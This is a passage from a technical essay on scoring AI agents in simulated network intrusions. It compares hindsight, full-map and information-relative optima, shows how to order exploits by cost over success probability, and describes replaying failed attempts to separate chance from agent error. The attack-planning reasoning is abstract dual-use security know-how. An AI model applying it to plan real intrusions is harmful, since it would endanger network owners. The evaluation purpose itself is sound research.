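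This verdict depends on the value of success. If success were worth 300 instead of 100, an attempt with a 5% chance would have an expected value of 300 × 0.05 − 10 = +5, and the attacker should go on. A model that counts only costs also depends on a chosen number, because it needs a penalty for giving up. A penalty of 100 for giving up leads to the same choices as a reward of 100 for success. Hoffmann considers these numbers difficult for users to set, although the result depends heavily on them.

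His preferred alternative is to give the attacker a fixed budget and maximise the probability of reaching the goal within it. This avoids assigning a value to success, but it can change which policy is best. When the budget is tight, a route that is certain to stay within it can beat one that uses less of it on average but sometimes exceeds it. An evaluator who publishes an information-relative optimum therefore has to state both what the agent knew and which quantity was optimised.

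### What a scan is worth

In the two-route example, the agent can always reach the target, so its policies differ only in cost. When the setting is hidden, it has three sensible policies. It can go straight to B, try A and fall back on B if A fails, or run the scan at a cost of 0.5 and then take A if the setting is favourable and B if it isn't.

| Policy | Cost if favourable (0.3) | Cost if unfavourable (0.7) | Average cost |
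|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A first, then B if needed | 1 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Scan first | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Setting known in advance | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |

Without a scan, the agent does best by trying A first, which averages 3.8. If it knew the setting without having to scan, it would average 3.1. The information is therefore worth up to 3.8 − 3.1 = 0.7, because in 70% of networks the agent would avoid a useless attempt on A, which adds 1.

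The scan provides the same information at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.2, so the information-relative optimum is 3.6. If the scan cost more than 0.7, the agent should skip it and try A, and the optimum would be 3.8. Kaelbling and colleagues state the general rule that an agent should gather information only when its value exceeds its cost.

Information has value only if it can change what the agent does. In the single-machine example, an attacker who starts with the first exploit will stop if it fails. Scanning in advance for the program the second exploit targets would be a waste, because the attacker won't use the result.

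Sarraute and colleagues built the POMDP model partly because the scans Core Security's planner relies on take time, generate network traffic, and still leave some uncertainty. In their test network, scanning a port has a cost of 10, the same as an exploit, and identifying a machine's operating system has a cost of 50. They based these values on Core Security's practical experience. The costs are too high for an attacker to scan everything just in case.

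After its scans, the planner treats the most plausible configuration as the true one. In the two-route example, the unfavourable configuration is the most plausible, with a probability of 0.7. A planner that took it as certain would go straight to B and incur 4 every time. It would never scan, because under that assumption there would be nothing left to learn.

An agent with the full map knows the setting and goes straight to the route that works, so its route contains no scan. Measured against that route, every scan counts as waste. The scan-first agent is therefore 0.5 over the shortest route on every network, even though no policy available to it has a lower average.

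### Blocked roads and failed exploits

A scan isn't always available, and the agent may learn whether a route is open only by going there. The best-known model of this situation is the Canadian traveller's problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991) describe in *Shortest paths without a map*. A driver has a complete road map, but snow may have blocked some of the roads. The driver finds out whether a road is open only on reaching one of its ends. If it is blocked, the driver has to go another way, which may mean driving back.

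Papadimitriou and Yannakakis compared the driver with someone who knew which roads were open, and they mainly studied the worst case. In the version closest to the information-relative optimum, each road has a known probability of being open. Tolpin, Paige and colleagues (2018) define this version in *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference*. The driver is given a start, a destination, and each road's length and probability of being open. The weather doesn't change during the trip, so a blocked road stays blocked. The task is to find the policy with the lowest expected distance, counting every stretch each time the driver covers it.

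Researchers who compare driving policies leave out cases in which snow blocks every route to the destination, because no policy can reach it in a finite distance. An evaluator of intrusions who left out networks with no way in would miss a difference between attackers, since a good attacker stops early on such a network and a poor one spends the whole budget.

Hoffmann adapted the problem to network attacks as the Canadian Hacker Problem, in which hosts replace towns and exploits replace roads. Each exploit has a cost and a probability of working, and the hacker may try it only once on each host. Unlike the driver, the hacker keeps every host already taken and so never has to go back after a failure. The driver can see from the near end whether a road is open, but the hacker has to try an exploit, and incur its cost, to find out whether it works.

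These differences can change which route is best. Suppose a direct route from the start to the target costs 12 and is always open. The alternative goes through a halfway point. Its first leg costs 4 and is always open, and its second costs 1 and is open with probability 0.5.

The halfway route totals 5 if the second leg is open. If it is blocked, the driver discovers this at the halfway point, goes back and takes the direct road, for a total of 4 + 4 + 12 = 20. The average is 12.5, compared with 12 for the direct road, so the driver should take the direct road from the start.

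An attacker on the same graph also has a total of 5 if the second leg works. If it fails, the total so far is 4 + 1 = 5, and the direct exploit from the starting host, which is still available, adds 12 to make 17. The average is 11, which is less than 12, so the attacker should try the halfway route first. Keeping the starting host avoids the return trip of 4 in half of the cases, which saves 2 on average. Failed attempts add 0.5 on average, so the attacker's average is 1.5 lower than 12.5.

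An evaluator who borrows a method from route planning should check whether it counts return trips before using it on a range. A reference policy built for drivers would explore too little, because it would count return trips that the attacker never makes.

### From the shortest path to the POMDP

The Canadian Hacker Problem lies between the shortest-path model and the full POMDP. Hoffmann arranges these models on two scales. The first is uncertainty, which may be absent, may concern only the outcomes of actions, or may concern the hidden state of the network. The second is how actions affect each other. In the simplest case, each action is one hop from a controlled host to a new one. In the next, an action may need several things at once, such as a foothold and a password, but never takes anything away. In the most general case, actions can also do damage, for example by crashing the target.

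| What is uncertain | One hop per action | Several requirements, nothing lost | General actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shortest path | Attack graphs | Classical planning |
| Outcomes of actions | Canadian Hacker Problem | Attack-asset MDP | General MDP |
| Hidden state of the network | Partially observable Canadian Hacker Problem | Attack-asset POMDP | General POMDP |

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a POMDP in which the agent always sees the current state, so only the results of its actions are uncertain. Hoffmann uses "attack assets" to mean anything an attacker gains and can use later, such as hosts, access rights and passwords.

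The partially observable Canadian Hacker Problem adds scans and lets different exploits' chances of success depend on each other. The hidden-setting version of the two-route example is an instance of this problem because its scan provides information about whether A will work. Without the scan, it is an ordinary Canadian Hacker Problem in which A succeeds with probability 0.3 and B with probability 1.

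The standard in the middle row is easier to compute. An evaluator can build it from the starting belief by giving each exploit a fixed success probability, equal to the chance that the target has the configuration the exploit needs. Sarraute (2012), in *Automated Attack Planning*, used fixed probabilities of this kind to plan attacks on networks of up to 1,000 hosts. But Hoffmann points out that these probabilities never change during the attack. If one exploit fails, the others keep the same probabilities, even when they depend on the same hidden setting.

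In the single-machine example with fixed probabilities, the second exploit still appears to have a 20% chance of success after the first has failed, so the model's optimal policy is to try it. This policy has a predicted value of 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, but its true value is the +6 calculated above. The best policy stops after one failure and gets +10. An evaluator who used 18 as the standard would demand more than any policy with the attacker's information can achieve, and would mark the decision to stop as an error.

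Hoffmann suggests a partial repair, in which the model records that an exploit has failed and rules out others that need the same configuration. In the single-machine example, the attacker would then stop after the first failure, as it should. But the repaired model would treat the protection as certainly on, when the true chance of success is still 5%. If success were worth 300, the attacker would therefore stop too soon. Hoffmann leaves open whether the error of such a repair can be guaranteed to stay within a limit.

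## Exploits that work only some of the time

An exploit with a success probability of 0.3 may work every time on 30% of machines, or 30% of the time on every machine. The Canadian Hacker Problem uses the same number for both, although an attacker whose exploit has just failed should react differently in the two cases. The exploit may also have failed because the agent used it wrongly, in which case the probability is little help in explaining the failure.

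### Hidden settings, chance and mistakes

If a hidden setting of the target blocks the exploit, every repetition will fail too, though a scan could have spared the attacker the first attempt. The POMDP model of penetration tests attributes every failure to such a setting.

Some exploits fail by chance even on a target whose configuration the attacker knows completely. *Aftershock* (2026) tested 17 working Android exploits ten times each on fresh virtual devices. Seven worked every time and the median success rate was 90%, but one worked in only three trials and another in only one. Much depended on timing, because some exploits rely on a race condition and work only if events inside the device happen in the right order. A scan can't predict that order. A retry may help if the failed attempt leaves the target running, but some failures crash it.

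An exploit that would have worked can also fail because the agent makes a mistake, such as aiming it at the wrong host or mistyping a parameter. Repeating the same command or scanning the target won't help. The agent has to find its mistake, and a score should count that mistake against the agent.

In the two-route example, suppose the hidden setting favours A, but the agent mistypes the command, fails and falls back on B, for a total cost of 5. An evaluator who doesn't check why A failed will think the setting was unfavourable, in which case 5 is the normal cost of trying A first. The cost of a correct attempt would have been 1, so the mistake added 4.

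An agent that doesn't notice its typing error will also treat the exploit's failure as evidence that the setting it depends on is unfavourable, and may drop other exploits that depend on the same setting.

### Replaying a failed attempt

Some mistakes are visible in the log. *Incalmo* (2025), a study of AI attacks on multi-host networks, compared failed commands with an attack graph and a handmade solution. It set aside commands that served no relevant task and checked the rest for wrong parameters and syntax errors. This took so much manual work that the study did it for only two networks.

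In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a similar job. Each model judge read the full log and classed the main obstacle as badly executed actions, poor planning, wrong beliefs about the state of the attack, failure to adapt, or faults in the test environment. In one scenario, where a human expert had already divided the attack into subtasks, execution was the leading diagnosis for three of four agents. All five judges chose it for GPT-5.1, but only two did for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Even full agreement among the judges would not show that their diagnosis was correct.

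A replay gives stronger evidence. The evaluator restores the network to its state just before the failed attempt and runs a correct version of the same exploit several times, restoring the state each time. The evaluator then does the same with the agent's own command.

| Cause of the failure | Agent's command, replayed | Correct command, replayed | Could a retry have helped? | Could a scan have helped? |
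|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden setting | always fails | always fails | no | yes |
| Chance | sometimes works | sometimes works | yes, if a miss does no harm | no |
| Agent's mistake | always fails | works, at least sometimes | only with a corrected command | no |

The correct version must use the same exploit against the same target. If the evaluator substitutes a different route, the result will also reflect a better choice of route.

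*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows why the agent's own command belongs in the comparison. It tests how well AI models diagnose failed runs by office agents. Canale and Soulis restore the state before a chosen step, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of five continuations after the agent's original action, since otherwise a lucky second try would look like a correct diagnosis. In a screening of 78 failed runs, each restarted five times with the original action, 16 succeeded at least twice. The simulated office is deterministic, so all the variation came from the agents. An evaluator who wants to measure the exploit should therefore replay a fixed command rather than let the agent write a new one.

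The agent's behavior can also vary between attempts. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the same agent repeat one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. An evaluator could use this method to find out whether the agent makes a particular mistake rarely or often.

Replays can also separate the effects of settings from chance. In *HAVE*, Sammartino and Pasquini (2026) restored a test machine from a snapshot before every trial. For one type of weakness, they made 100 attempts at each of three levels of protection. All succeeded at the lowest level, 20% at the middle level and none at the highest. The differences between levels come from the setting. Since the configuration was the same in all 100 trials at the middle level, the mix of successes and failures there comes from chance.

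Replaying a run only works if the evaluator restores the right things. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, rebuilt 71 failed runs from a test environment with simulated apps by executing the recorded code again. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the difference was in the printed output. When only database changes and test results had to match, the counts were 66 and 70.

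Resetting the random number generator helps reproduce a run exactly, but it would prevent the evaluator from testing whether the outcome depended on chance. Every replay would get the same random draw, so an exploit that works half the time would always work or always fail, as it would if a hidden setting determined the outcome. To measure the effect of chance, the evaluator should restore whatever was fixed before the attempt and let the rest vary.

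A replay also needs a check that the exploit caused the success. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents submit exploits for 13 Android apps and replayed each one from a fixed starting state. For all 25 combinations of app and attacker type, they also replayed an exploit that did nothing, and none of their checks registered a success.

Chance and mistakes are harder to separate when the agent writes its own exploits. Some of the fully reliable exploits in *Aftershock* check the conditions before taking a risky step, so that a miss does no damage. If an agent's exploit works 30% of the time and a more careful version would always work, a failure is partly bad luck and partly the agent's fault. An evaluator could attribute the failure rate of a well-made reference version to chance and any failures above that rate to the agent.

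### The try-once rule

Core Security measured each exploit's success probability by running it against targets with many different operating systems and software versions. The result largely reflects how many configurations the exploit works on. Hoffmann warns against a planner that uses this figure as the probability of success for every attempt. The exploit will never work on a target with the wrong configuration, but the planner treats each attempt as independent, so in that model an attacker who keeps trying is certain to get in eventually.

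In the two-route example with the hidden setting, such a model gives ten attempts at A a 97% chance of success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The true figure is 30%, the same as for one attempt. The planner would also predict that repeating A until it works takes an average effort of 1/0.3 = 3.33, so it would never use B. The best achievable policy, which scans first, averages 3.6. In 70% of networks, an attacker who followed the planner's route would never reach the target.

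Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each exploit at most once on each target. The planner keeps a list of the available exploits and removes each one after use. Because the number of exploits and targets is finite, every attack must also end. In the two-route example, the attacker would try A once and then take B if A fails, for an average of 3.8, which is the correct value for this policy.

The try-once rule doesn't stop the planner from overrating similar exploits after one fails. In the single-machine example, the rule only forbids repeating the first exploit, so the planner could still try the second based on an outdated 20% chance of success.

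The rule is also too strict when failures are due to chance and do no harm. Hoffmann accepts that an outcome may depend on something like which programs are running, but considers this infrequent. Such variation was common in the *Aftershock* trials, where ten of the 17 exploits failed at least once. If A failed purely by chance and the attacker could safely try again, 3.33 would be the right standard, and switching to B after one failure would be a mistake. The two-route example excludes this case by allowing only one try at A.

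Many exploits fall in between. Suppose one exploit had the three success rates that Sammartino and Pasquini measured, and an attacker was equally likely to face each level of protection. The first attempt would succeed with probability 0.4. A failure would rule out the lowest level and make the highest more likely, so a second attempt would succeed with probability of only about 0.09. A model with fixed probabilities would still give 0.4, and the try-once rule would forbid a second attempt. An attacker who updates after the failure would get the correct probability and could decide whether trying again is worthwhile.

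### Which exploit to try first

Suppose an attacker has several exploits for the same target and tries them one at a time, each at most once, until one works or all have failed. If the exploits succeed or fail independently, the order that takes the least effort on average is found by dividing the effort each exploit takes by its probability of success, then trying them from the smallest result to the largest.

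Exploit X costs 2 and works with probability 0.5, so its ratio of cost to probability is 4. Exploit Y costs 1 and works with probability 0.2, so its ratio is 5. X should go first because its ratio is lower, even though it costs twice as much.

| What would work | Probability | Cost, X first | Cost, Y first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only X | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Only Y | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
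| Neither | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The advantage comes from skipping the second exploit when the first one works. Trying X first saves the attacker the 1 that Y would take half the time, for an average saving of 0.5. Trying Y first saves the 2 that X would take a fifth of the time, for an average saving of 0.4.

The same comparison proves the rule for any number of exploits. Take two neighbours in the order, i and j, with costs tᵢ and tⱼ and success probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ. Swapping them doesn't affect the exploits before them. It doesn't affect the later ones either, because the attacker gets to those only if both i and j fail, and the order doesn't change the probability of that. Putting i first is therefore cheaper if

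tᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) tⱼ < tⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) tᵢ

which simplifies to tᵢ/pᵢ < tⱼ/pⱼ. Whenever a neighbour with a larger ratio comes first, a swap lowers the average cost. Repeated swaps lead to the order with ascending ratios.

In the 20% of runs where Y would have worked, the hindsight optimum is 1, but an agent that starts with X scores 2 or 3. An evaluator who compares the two will mark starting with X as a mistake, although it was correct given the information available.

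Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes (2013), in *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios*, state the same rule and prove it by induction. As of July 2011, the automated tools they surveyed didn't use it. For example, one launched its exploits in arbitrary order, and another accounted for running time but not the probability of success.

The rule depends on independence, an assumption they leave for future work to relax. Suppose the attacker also has a near copy of X that costs 2.2 and works on exactly the same machines. Its ratio is 4.4, so the rule places it between X and Y. But the attacker tries the copy only after X has failed, when the copy is certain to fail too, and this wastes 2.2 in half of all runs.

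### From single exploits to whole paths

Sarraute and colleagues extend the rule to strategies, meaning fixed sequences of actions that must all succeed. A strategy's expected cost T counts each step only if the attacker reaches it, and its success probability P is the product of its steps' success probabilities. The attacker should try strategies in ascending order of T/P.

For example, suppose a strategy has two steps that cost 1 each and work with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. Then T = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and P = 0.4, which gives a ratio of 3.75, so the strategy should come before X. Once the first step works, the ratio for the remaining step is 1/0.8 = 1.25. A successful step always lowers the ratio, so the attacker has no reason to switch to another strategy halfway through.

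If all the actions in a group must succeed but can come in any order, the attacker minimizes expected effort by trying them in increasing order of t/(1 − p), where t is an action's effort and p is its probability of success. An early failure saves the effort of the remaining actions. For example, if two checks take 1 unit of effort each and succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, starting with the less likely one takes 1.5 units on average, while starting with the other takes 1.9.

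For a whole network, they compute T and P for each hop between hosts, then run Dijkstra's algorithm, modified to settle the host with the lowest T/P at each step instead of the one with the lowest cost. They describe the resulting path as an approximation to the lowest-cost attack.

A small network shows what it can miss. A direct exploit from the start to the target takes 6 units of effort and always works. The attacker can also take over a halfway host with 2 units, which always works. From there, the attacker can try once to take over each of two more hosts. Each attempt takes 1 unit and succeeds with probability 0.5. From either of these hosts, reaching the target takes 1 more unit and always works.

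A path through the halfway host has T = 2 + 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 and P = 0.5, so its ratio is 7. The direct exploit has a ratio of 6, and the algorithm chooses it. But an attacker who takes the halfway host can try both hosts beyond it and still fall back on the direct exploit. This policy costs

2 + 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6) = 5.75

on average. The algorithm misses it because it judges each path separately, as if a second path would mean paying for the halfway host again.

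An evaluator should also not use the ratio itself as a reference cost. T/P is the average cost of repeating the whole strategy until it works, if each attempt is independent. For route A this is 3.33, the figure that the try-once rule excludes. The evaluator should use the ratio to order the exploits, then calculate the expected cost of trying them in that order.

### The full-map optimum

The full-map optimum is the lowest expected cost for an attacker who knows every hidden setting and how likely each exploit is to work on its actual target, but not how the chance events will turn out.

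In the pure-chance version of the two-route example, the attacker with the map knows that A works with probability 0.3 and that B always works. The ratios of cost to success probability are 3.33 for A and 4 for B, so the attacker should try A first, for an average cost of 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8. An attacker with foresight would try A only when it was going to work, for an average cost of 3.1. The 0.7 difference comes from trying A in the 70% of runs where it fails. No scan can close this gap, because chance decides whether A works only when it is tried.

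| Version | Hindsight optimum | Full-map optimum | Information-relative optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden setting, with a scan for 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Pure chance | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The full-map optimum shows whether an agent lacked information or foresight. If a hidden setting determines whether the exploit works, the map would have lowered the agent's best average from 3.6 to 3.1, but if the outcome is pure chance, the map would have made no difference. The average hindsight optimum can't distinguish these cases because it is 3.1 in both.

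Schwartz's maximum of 17 points could be reached only if every exploit worked the first time. This made it even stricter than the average hindsight optimum, since an attacker with the full map could not average 17 if any exploit on the route could fail.

To compute the full-map optimum, an evaluator needs each exploit's success rate on the host it targets. Replaying the exploit from a snapshot enough times gives a good estimate of this rate. A rate averaged over many machines, like Core Security's, belongs in the starting belief of an agent that doesn't yet know which machine it is facing. With the three levels of protection, that average would be 40%, while the rate on the actual host would be 100%, 20% or 0%.

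## Regret: separating missing information, bad luck and bad decisions

Regret is an agent's cost minus the lowest cost it could have achieved, so it depends on what the evaluator thinks was possible. Hindsight regret is the agent's cost minus the hindsight optimum for the same run. Information-relative regret is the agent's expected cost minus the information-relative optimum.

In the hidden-setting version of the two-route example, an agent that always goes straight to route B incurs a cost of 4. Its hindsight regret is 3 when the setting favours A and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9. Its information-relative regret is 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. The 0.5 difference is the cost of the scan, which even the best policy needs if it starts without the map.

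Researchers use "regret" for both quantities, and for a third that lies between them. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) compares a policy with the best policy that starts from the same belief, so this regret is information-relative. *The Bayesian Prophet* (Vera and Banerjee, 2019) studies decisions such as selling airline seats to customers who arrive one by one. It compares the seller with a "prophet" who knows every future arrival, which gives hindsight regret.

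Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, consider a gambler who repeatedly chooses between two biased coins without knowing which is better. They measure regret against a benchmark player who knows the better coin but can't foresee the tosses, much like an attacker with the full map. Even a gambler who plays as well as possible has some regret by this measure, unless they were certain about the coins from the start. Readers therefore need to know the benchmark to interpret a published regret figure.

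### Four costs in order

The three optima and the agent's own cost always come in the same order:

average hindsight optimum ≤ average full-map optimum ≤ information-relative optimum ≤ agent's expected cost

All four are averages over the networks the agent might face, weighted by the starting belief, and over chance events.

For the proof, it helps to imagine that every chance event is settled before the run and sealed in an envelope. One envelope holds the answer to whether A will work if anyone tries it. Vera and Banerjee note that any decision process with random results can be rewritten in this form. The cost of a run then depends on only three things: the policy π, the network n and the contents of the envelopes e. Call it c(π, n, e), and write E for an average over whatever stands below it. The chain becomes

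Eₙ,ₑ [min over π of c(π, n, e)] ≤ Eₙ [min over π of Eₑ c(π, n, e)] ≤ min over π of Eₙ,ₑ c(π, n, e) ≤ Eₙ,ₑ c(agent, n, e)

Each inequality on the left holds because a person with more information can ignore it. Someone who can read the envelopes could still follow the best policy for the full map and incur the same cost as the map's owner in every run, so the cost of their own best policy is no higher. Similarly, the map's owner could follow the best policy for an agent without the map, including its scans. The last inequality holds because the information-relative optimum is the lowest cost of any policy in the model, and the agent's own behaviour is one of those policies, provided that the model includes all the agent's actions and information.

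Because the set of policies stays the same and only the position of the minimum changes, it is easy to compute the wrong standard by accident. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers only policies that act on what the agent can observe, but it picks the best of them separately for each test level and then averages the results. In the two-route example, this would pick "A first" for the favourable networks, at a cost of 1, and "straight to B" for the others, at a cost of 4. Neither policy uses hidden information, but choosing between them requires knowing which kind of network it is, so the average cost is 3.1, the same as for someone with the map. The paper therefore warns that there may be no policy with zero expected regret.

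The chain also means that the average hindsight optimum is a lower bound on any agent's expected cost. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) describes how to compute such a bound by simulating many scenarios and finding the lowest-cost actions in each. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) notes that bounds based on perfect information can be quite loose.

### Luck, missing information and avoidable loss

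The agent's average hindsight regret is the sum of the three gaps between the four costs. The gap between the hindsight optimum and the full-map optimum is luck, or what an attacker with the map would save by foreseeing chance events. The gap between the full-map optimum and the information-relative optimum is missing information. The gap between the information-relative optimum and the agent's own cost is avoidable loss, or information-relative regret.

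For the agent that always takes B, they are as follows:

| | Hidden setting, with a scan | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average hindsight optimum | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| + luck | 0 | 0.7 |
| + missing information | 0.5 | 0 |
| + avoidable loss | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| = agent's expected cost | 4 | 4 |

In both versions, the agent does the same thing at the same cost, and its average hindsight regret is 0.9. But it could have saved 0.4 by scanning first in the version with the hidden setting, and only 0.2, by trying A, in the version with pure chance.

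The choice of benchmark also matters in larger problems. In *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2019) tested policies that have to learn which of five options with random payoffs is best. Over 500 choices, one policy earned 88% of what someone who knew every option's average payoff would earn, and 94% of a tighter bound that allows for the need to learn those averages.

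If the stricter benchmark is 100, the policy earned 88 and the tighter bound is 88/0.94, or about 94. So about half of the apparent shortfall of 12 was unavoidable for any policy. Some of the other half may have been unavoidable too, because the tighter bound is only an upper limit on what the best policy could earn.

### Travellers who know which roads are open

In *Bayesian Policy Search for Stochastic Domains*, Tolpin, Zhou and Yang (2020) tested learned policies on the Canadian traveller's problem, in which snow may have blocked some of the roads. Their test network had 20 nodes and 46 edges, and they varied the probability that a road was open. They compared the policies with a "clairvoyant" agent, which knew the state of every road in advance and took the shortest open path, and used a random agent as the low baseline.

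The learned policies all explored by depth-first search, following one road onwards and backing up at a dead end. They differed only in the order in which they tried the roads at each junction. Tolpin, Zhou and Yang ran their policy search for 100,000 iterations at each setting and estimated each policy's average distance from 10,000 simulated trips. As they made the search concentrate more on the best policies, the results improved and then levelled off.

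The state of the roads is fixed before the trip, so the clairvoyant's distance is both the hindsight optimum and the full-map optimum, and the luck gap is zero. The extra distance travelled under the learned policies must therefore come from missing information and avoidable loss. The experiment can't separate the two, because it doesn't establish how far a traveller would go under the best policy without the map. The levelling off indicates only that the search had stopped finding better depth-first policies. A traveller who sometimes turned back before reaching a dead end might have done better.

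The halfway-route example shows what such a separation would look like. The direct road costs 12, and the halfway route costs 5 if it is open, which it is half the time. A clairvoyant driver, who knows in advance whether it is open, averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.5. The best driver without that knowledge takes the direct road for 12. A driver who tries the halfway route first averages 12.5, or 47% more than the clairvoyant driver. Of that difference of 4, 3.5 is due to missing information and only 0.5 is avoidable, so the best choice of route without that information would have lowered this driver's average by just 4%.

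On the larger network, the missing figure is hard to compute. A traveller's belief is a location plus a status for each road (open, blocked or unknown). Eyerich, Keller and Helmert (2010) use this in *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler's Problem* to bound the number of possible beliefs. For 20 nodes and 46 roads, the bound is 20 × 3⁴⁶, or about 1.8 × 10²³. The exact methods they reviewed could not handle more than 15 unknown roads.

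Researchers sometimes use a good rule of thumb as the reference instead. In *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs*, van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2016) trained similar policies on networks of 20 and 50 nodes. They compared these with an optimistic driver, who always follows the shortest route that might still be open. The learned policies averaged about the same distance as the optimistic driver, which the paper describes as close to optimal. But Eyerich and colleagues proved that the optimistic driver can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy on some networks, so matching its average distance is weak evidence that little avoidable loss remains.

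### Beating the optimum in a single run

On this scale, where lower is better, no agent can score below a correctly computed hindsight optimum, but agents often score below the information-relative optimum. In the pure-chance version of the two-route example, the information-relative optimum is 3.8, yet an agent that tries A scores only 1 in the 30% of runs where A works.

If the outcome depends on pure chance, repeating the run brings the average towards 3.8. If it depends on a hidden setting, repeating the run on the same network gives the same result. An agent that always tries A first will score 1 every time if the evaluator's network has the favourable setting, far below the information-relative optimum of 3.6, and 5 every time if it has the unfavourable one. Its average is 3.8 only across many networks, 30% of which have the favourable setting.

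This is a practical problem for cyber ranges, because ten attempts on The Last Ones all use the same network. An agent whose habits happen to suit that network could beat the information-relative optimum in all ten without making better decisions than the best policy. Shuffling the hosts between runs, as Becker and colleagues did, helps if the shuffled networks match the belief used to calculate the optimum.

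### Splitting a run into decisions and luck

An evaluator who can compute the best expected cost from every belief can learn more from a single run by going through it step by step. As before, V*(b) is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from belief b. Let Q*(b, a) be the expected cost of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q*(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) c(s, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V*(b′)

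V*(b) is the smallest of these values over all actions. The decision loss of an action is how far it is above the smallest:

decision loss = Q*(b, a) − V*(b)

It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. After the action, the agent has paid some actual cost and has a new belief b′. The luck in this step is the difference between how things now look and how they looked just before the result came in:

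luck = actual cost of the step + V*(b′) − Q*(b, a)

A positive value is bad luck. The average is zero, because Q*(b, a) is by definition the average of the actual cost plus V*(b′).

Adding the two equations removes Q*:

decision loss + luck = actual cost of the step + V*(b′) − V*(b)

Now add this up over all the steps of the run. The new belief after one step is the old belief at the next, so each V* in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The last V* is zero because the agent has reached the goal. What remains is

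actual total cost − V*(b₀) = sum of decision losses + sum of luck terms

The luck terms average to zero over many runs, so an agent's information-relative regret is its expected total decision loss per run.

In the pure-chance version of the two-route example, the lowest achievable expected cost, V*(b₀), is 3.8. One agent tries A, the best choice, so its decision loss is 0. A fails and the agent's total cost is 5, which is 1.2 above V*(b₀) because of bad luck. A second agent goes straight to B, which has an expected cost of 4, so its decision loss is 0.2. B always works, so luck plays no part. The first agent made the better decision, even though its total cost was higher.

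A good result can also hide a mistake. Suppose an agent is searching the ten look-alike servers for the one that holds the credential. It inspects two without success, forgets and inspects the first again, then finds the credential on a third server. The lowest expected remaining cost is 6.5 at the start and falls by 0.5 with each server the agent rules out.

| Step | Actual cost | Best expected cost before | Best expected cost after | Decision loss | Luck |
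|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New server, nothing found | 1 | 6.5 | 6 | 0 | +0.5 |
| New server, nothing found | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Old server again | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |
| New server, credential found and used | 2 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Total | 5 | | | 1 | −2.5 |

The agent finished 1.5 below the optimum of 6.5. Its good luck totaled 2.5, and it wasted 1 of that on the repeated inspection.

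Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a similar identity for agents that maximise a reward and can see the full state. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player called "nature". The result of a run is then the sum of the average result, the effects of the agent's moves and the effects of nature's moves. They call the agent's effects skill and nature's effects luck. For example, two people who buy lottery tickets show equal skill even if only one wins.

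Their reference point can be the average result of any policy, so an agent's moves can count in its favor as well as against it. When the reference is the best policy, no move can do better than the best one, so decision losses are never negative. The identity also holds for an agent without the map, because its belief can be treated as the state.

Luck in this identity is broader than the luck gap between the hindsight and full-map optima, because it includes being put on a favourable network, which isn't a chance event for someone who has the map. In the hidden-setting version, an agent that tries A first has a decision loss of 3.8 − 3.6 = 0.2 because it should have scanned. It also has bad luck of 1.2 if the setting is unfavourable, or good luck of 2.8 if it is favourable. This luck averages zero over the assumed networks, but not over repeated runs on one of them.

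### The same steps with hindsight

Hindsight regret can also be split step by step. For each of the agent's actions, Vera and Banerjee calculate how much compensation the prophet would need to accept it. The compensation is zero if the prophet would also choose that action. The amounts for a run add up exactly to its hindsight regret.

One of their examples is a skier who can rent skis for 1 dollar a day or buy them for a fixed price, without knowing how long the snow will last. Suppose the price is 4 dollars, the snow lasts six days, and the skier rents for three days and buys on the fourth. On each of the first two days the prophet would rather buy, so renting adds a regret of 1. On the third day, with four days left, renting and buying cost the same. On the fourth, with three days left, the prophet would rather rent, so buying adds another 1. The total regret is 3, which is the 7 dollars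 the skier paid minus the 4 that buying on the first day would have cost.

This calculation has no separate term for luck, so it counts anything the skier could not have known about the weather as regret for one of the skier's decisions. In the search through ten servers, the agent's hindsight regret is 5 − 2 = 3, with 1 for each of the three inspections that found nothing, although only the repeated inspection was a mistake.

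Mixing the two methods, by judging each action on the cost to someone with full knowledge from there onwards, can favour the wrong action, although full-knowledge costs are much easier to compute than V*. Suppose a direct exploit costs 5 and always works. The agent could instead take over a halfway host for 1, from which exactly one of two further exploits will work. Each costs 3, and the agent can't tell which is the right one. The mixed method scores the halfway route at 1 + 3 = 4, because someone with full knowledge would choose the right exploit first. But the agent's average cost on that route is 1 + 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, so the direct exploit is better.

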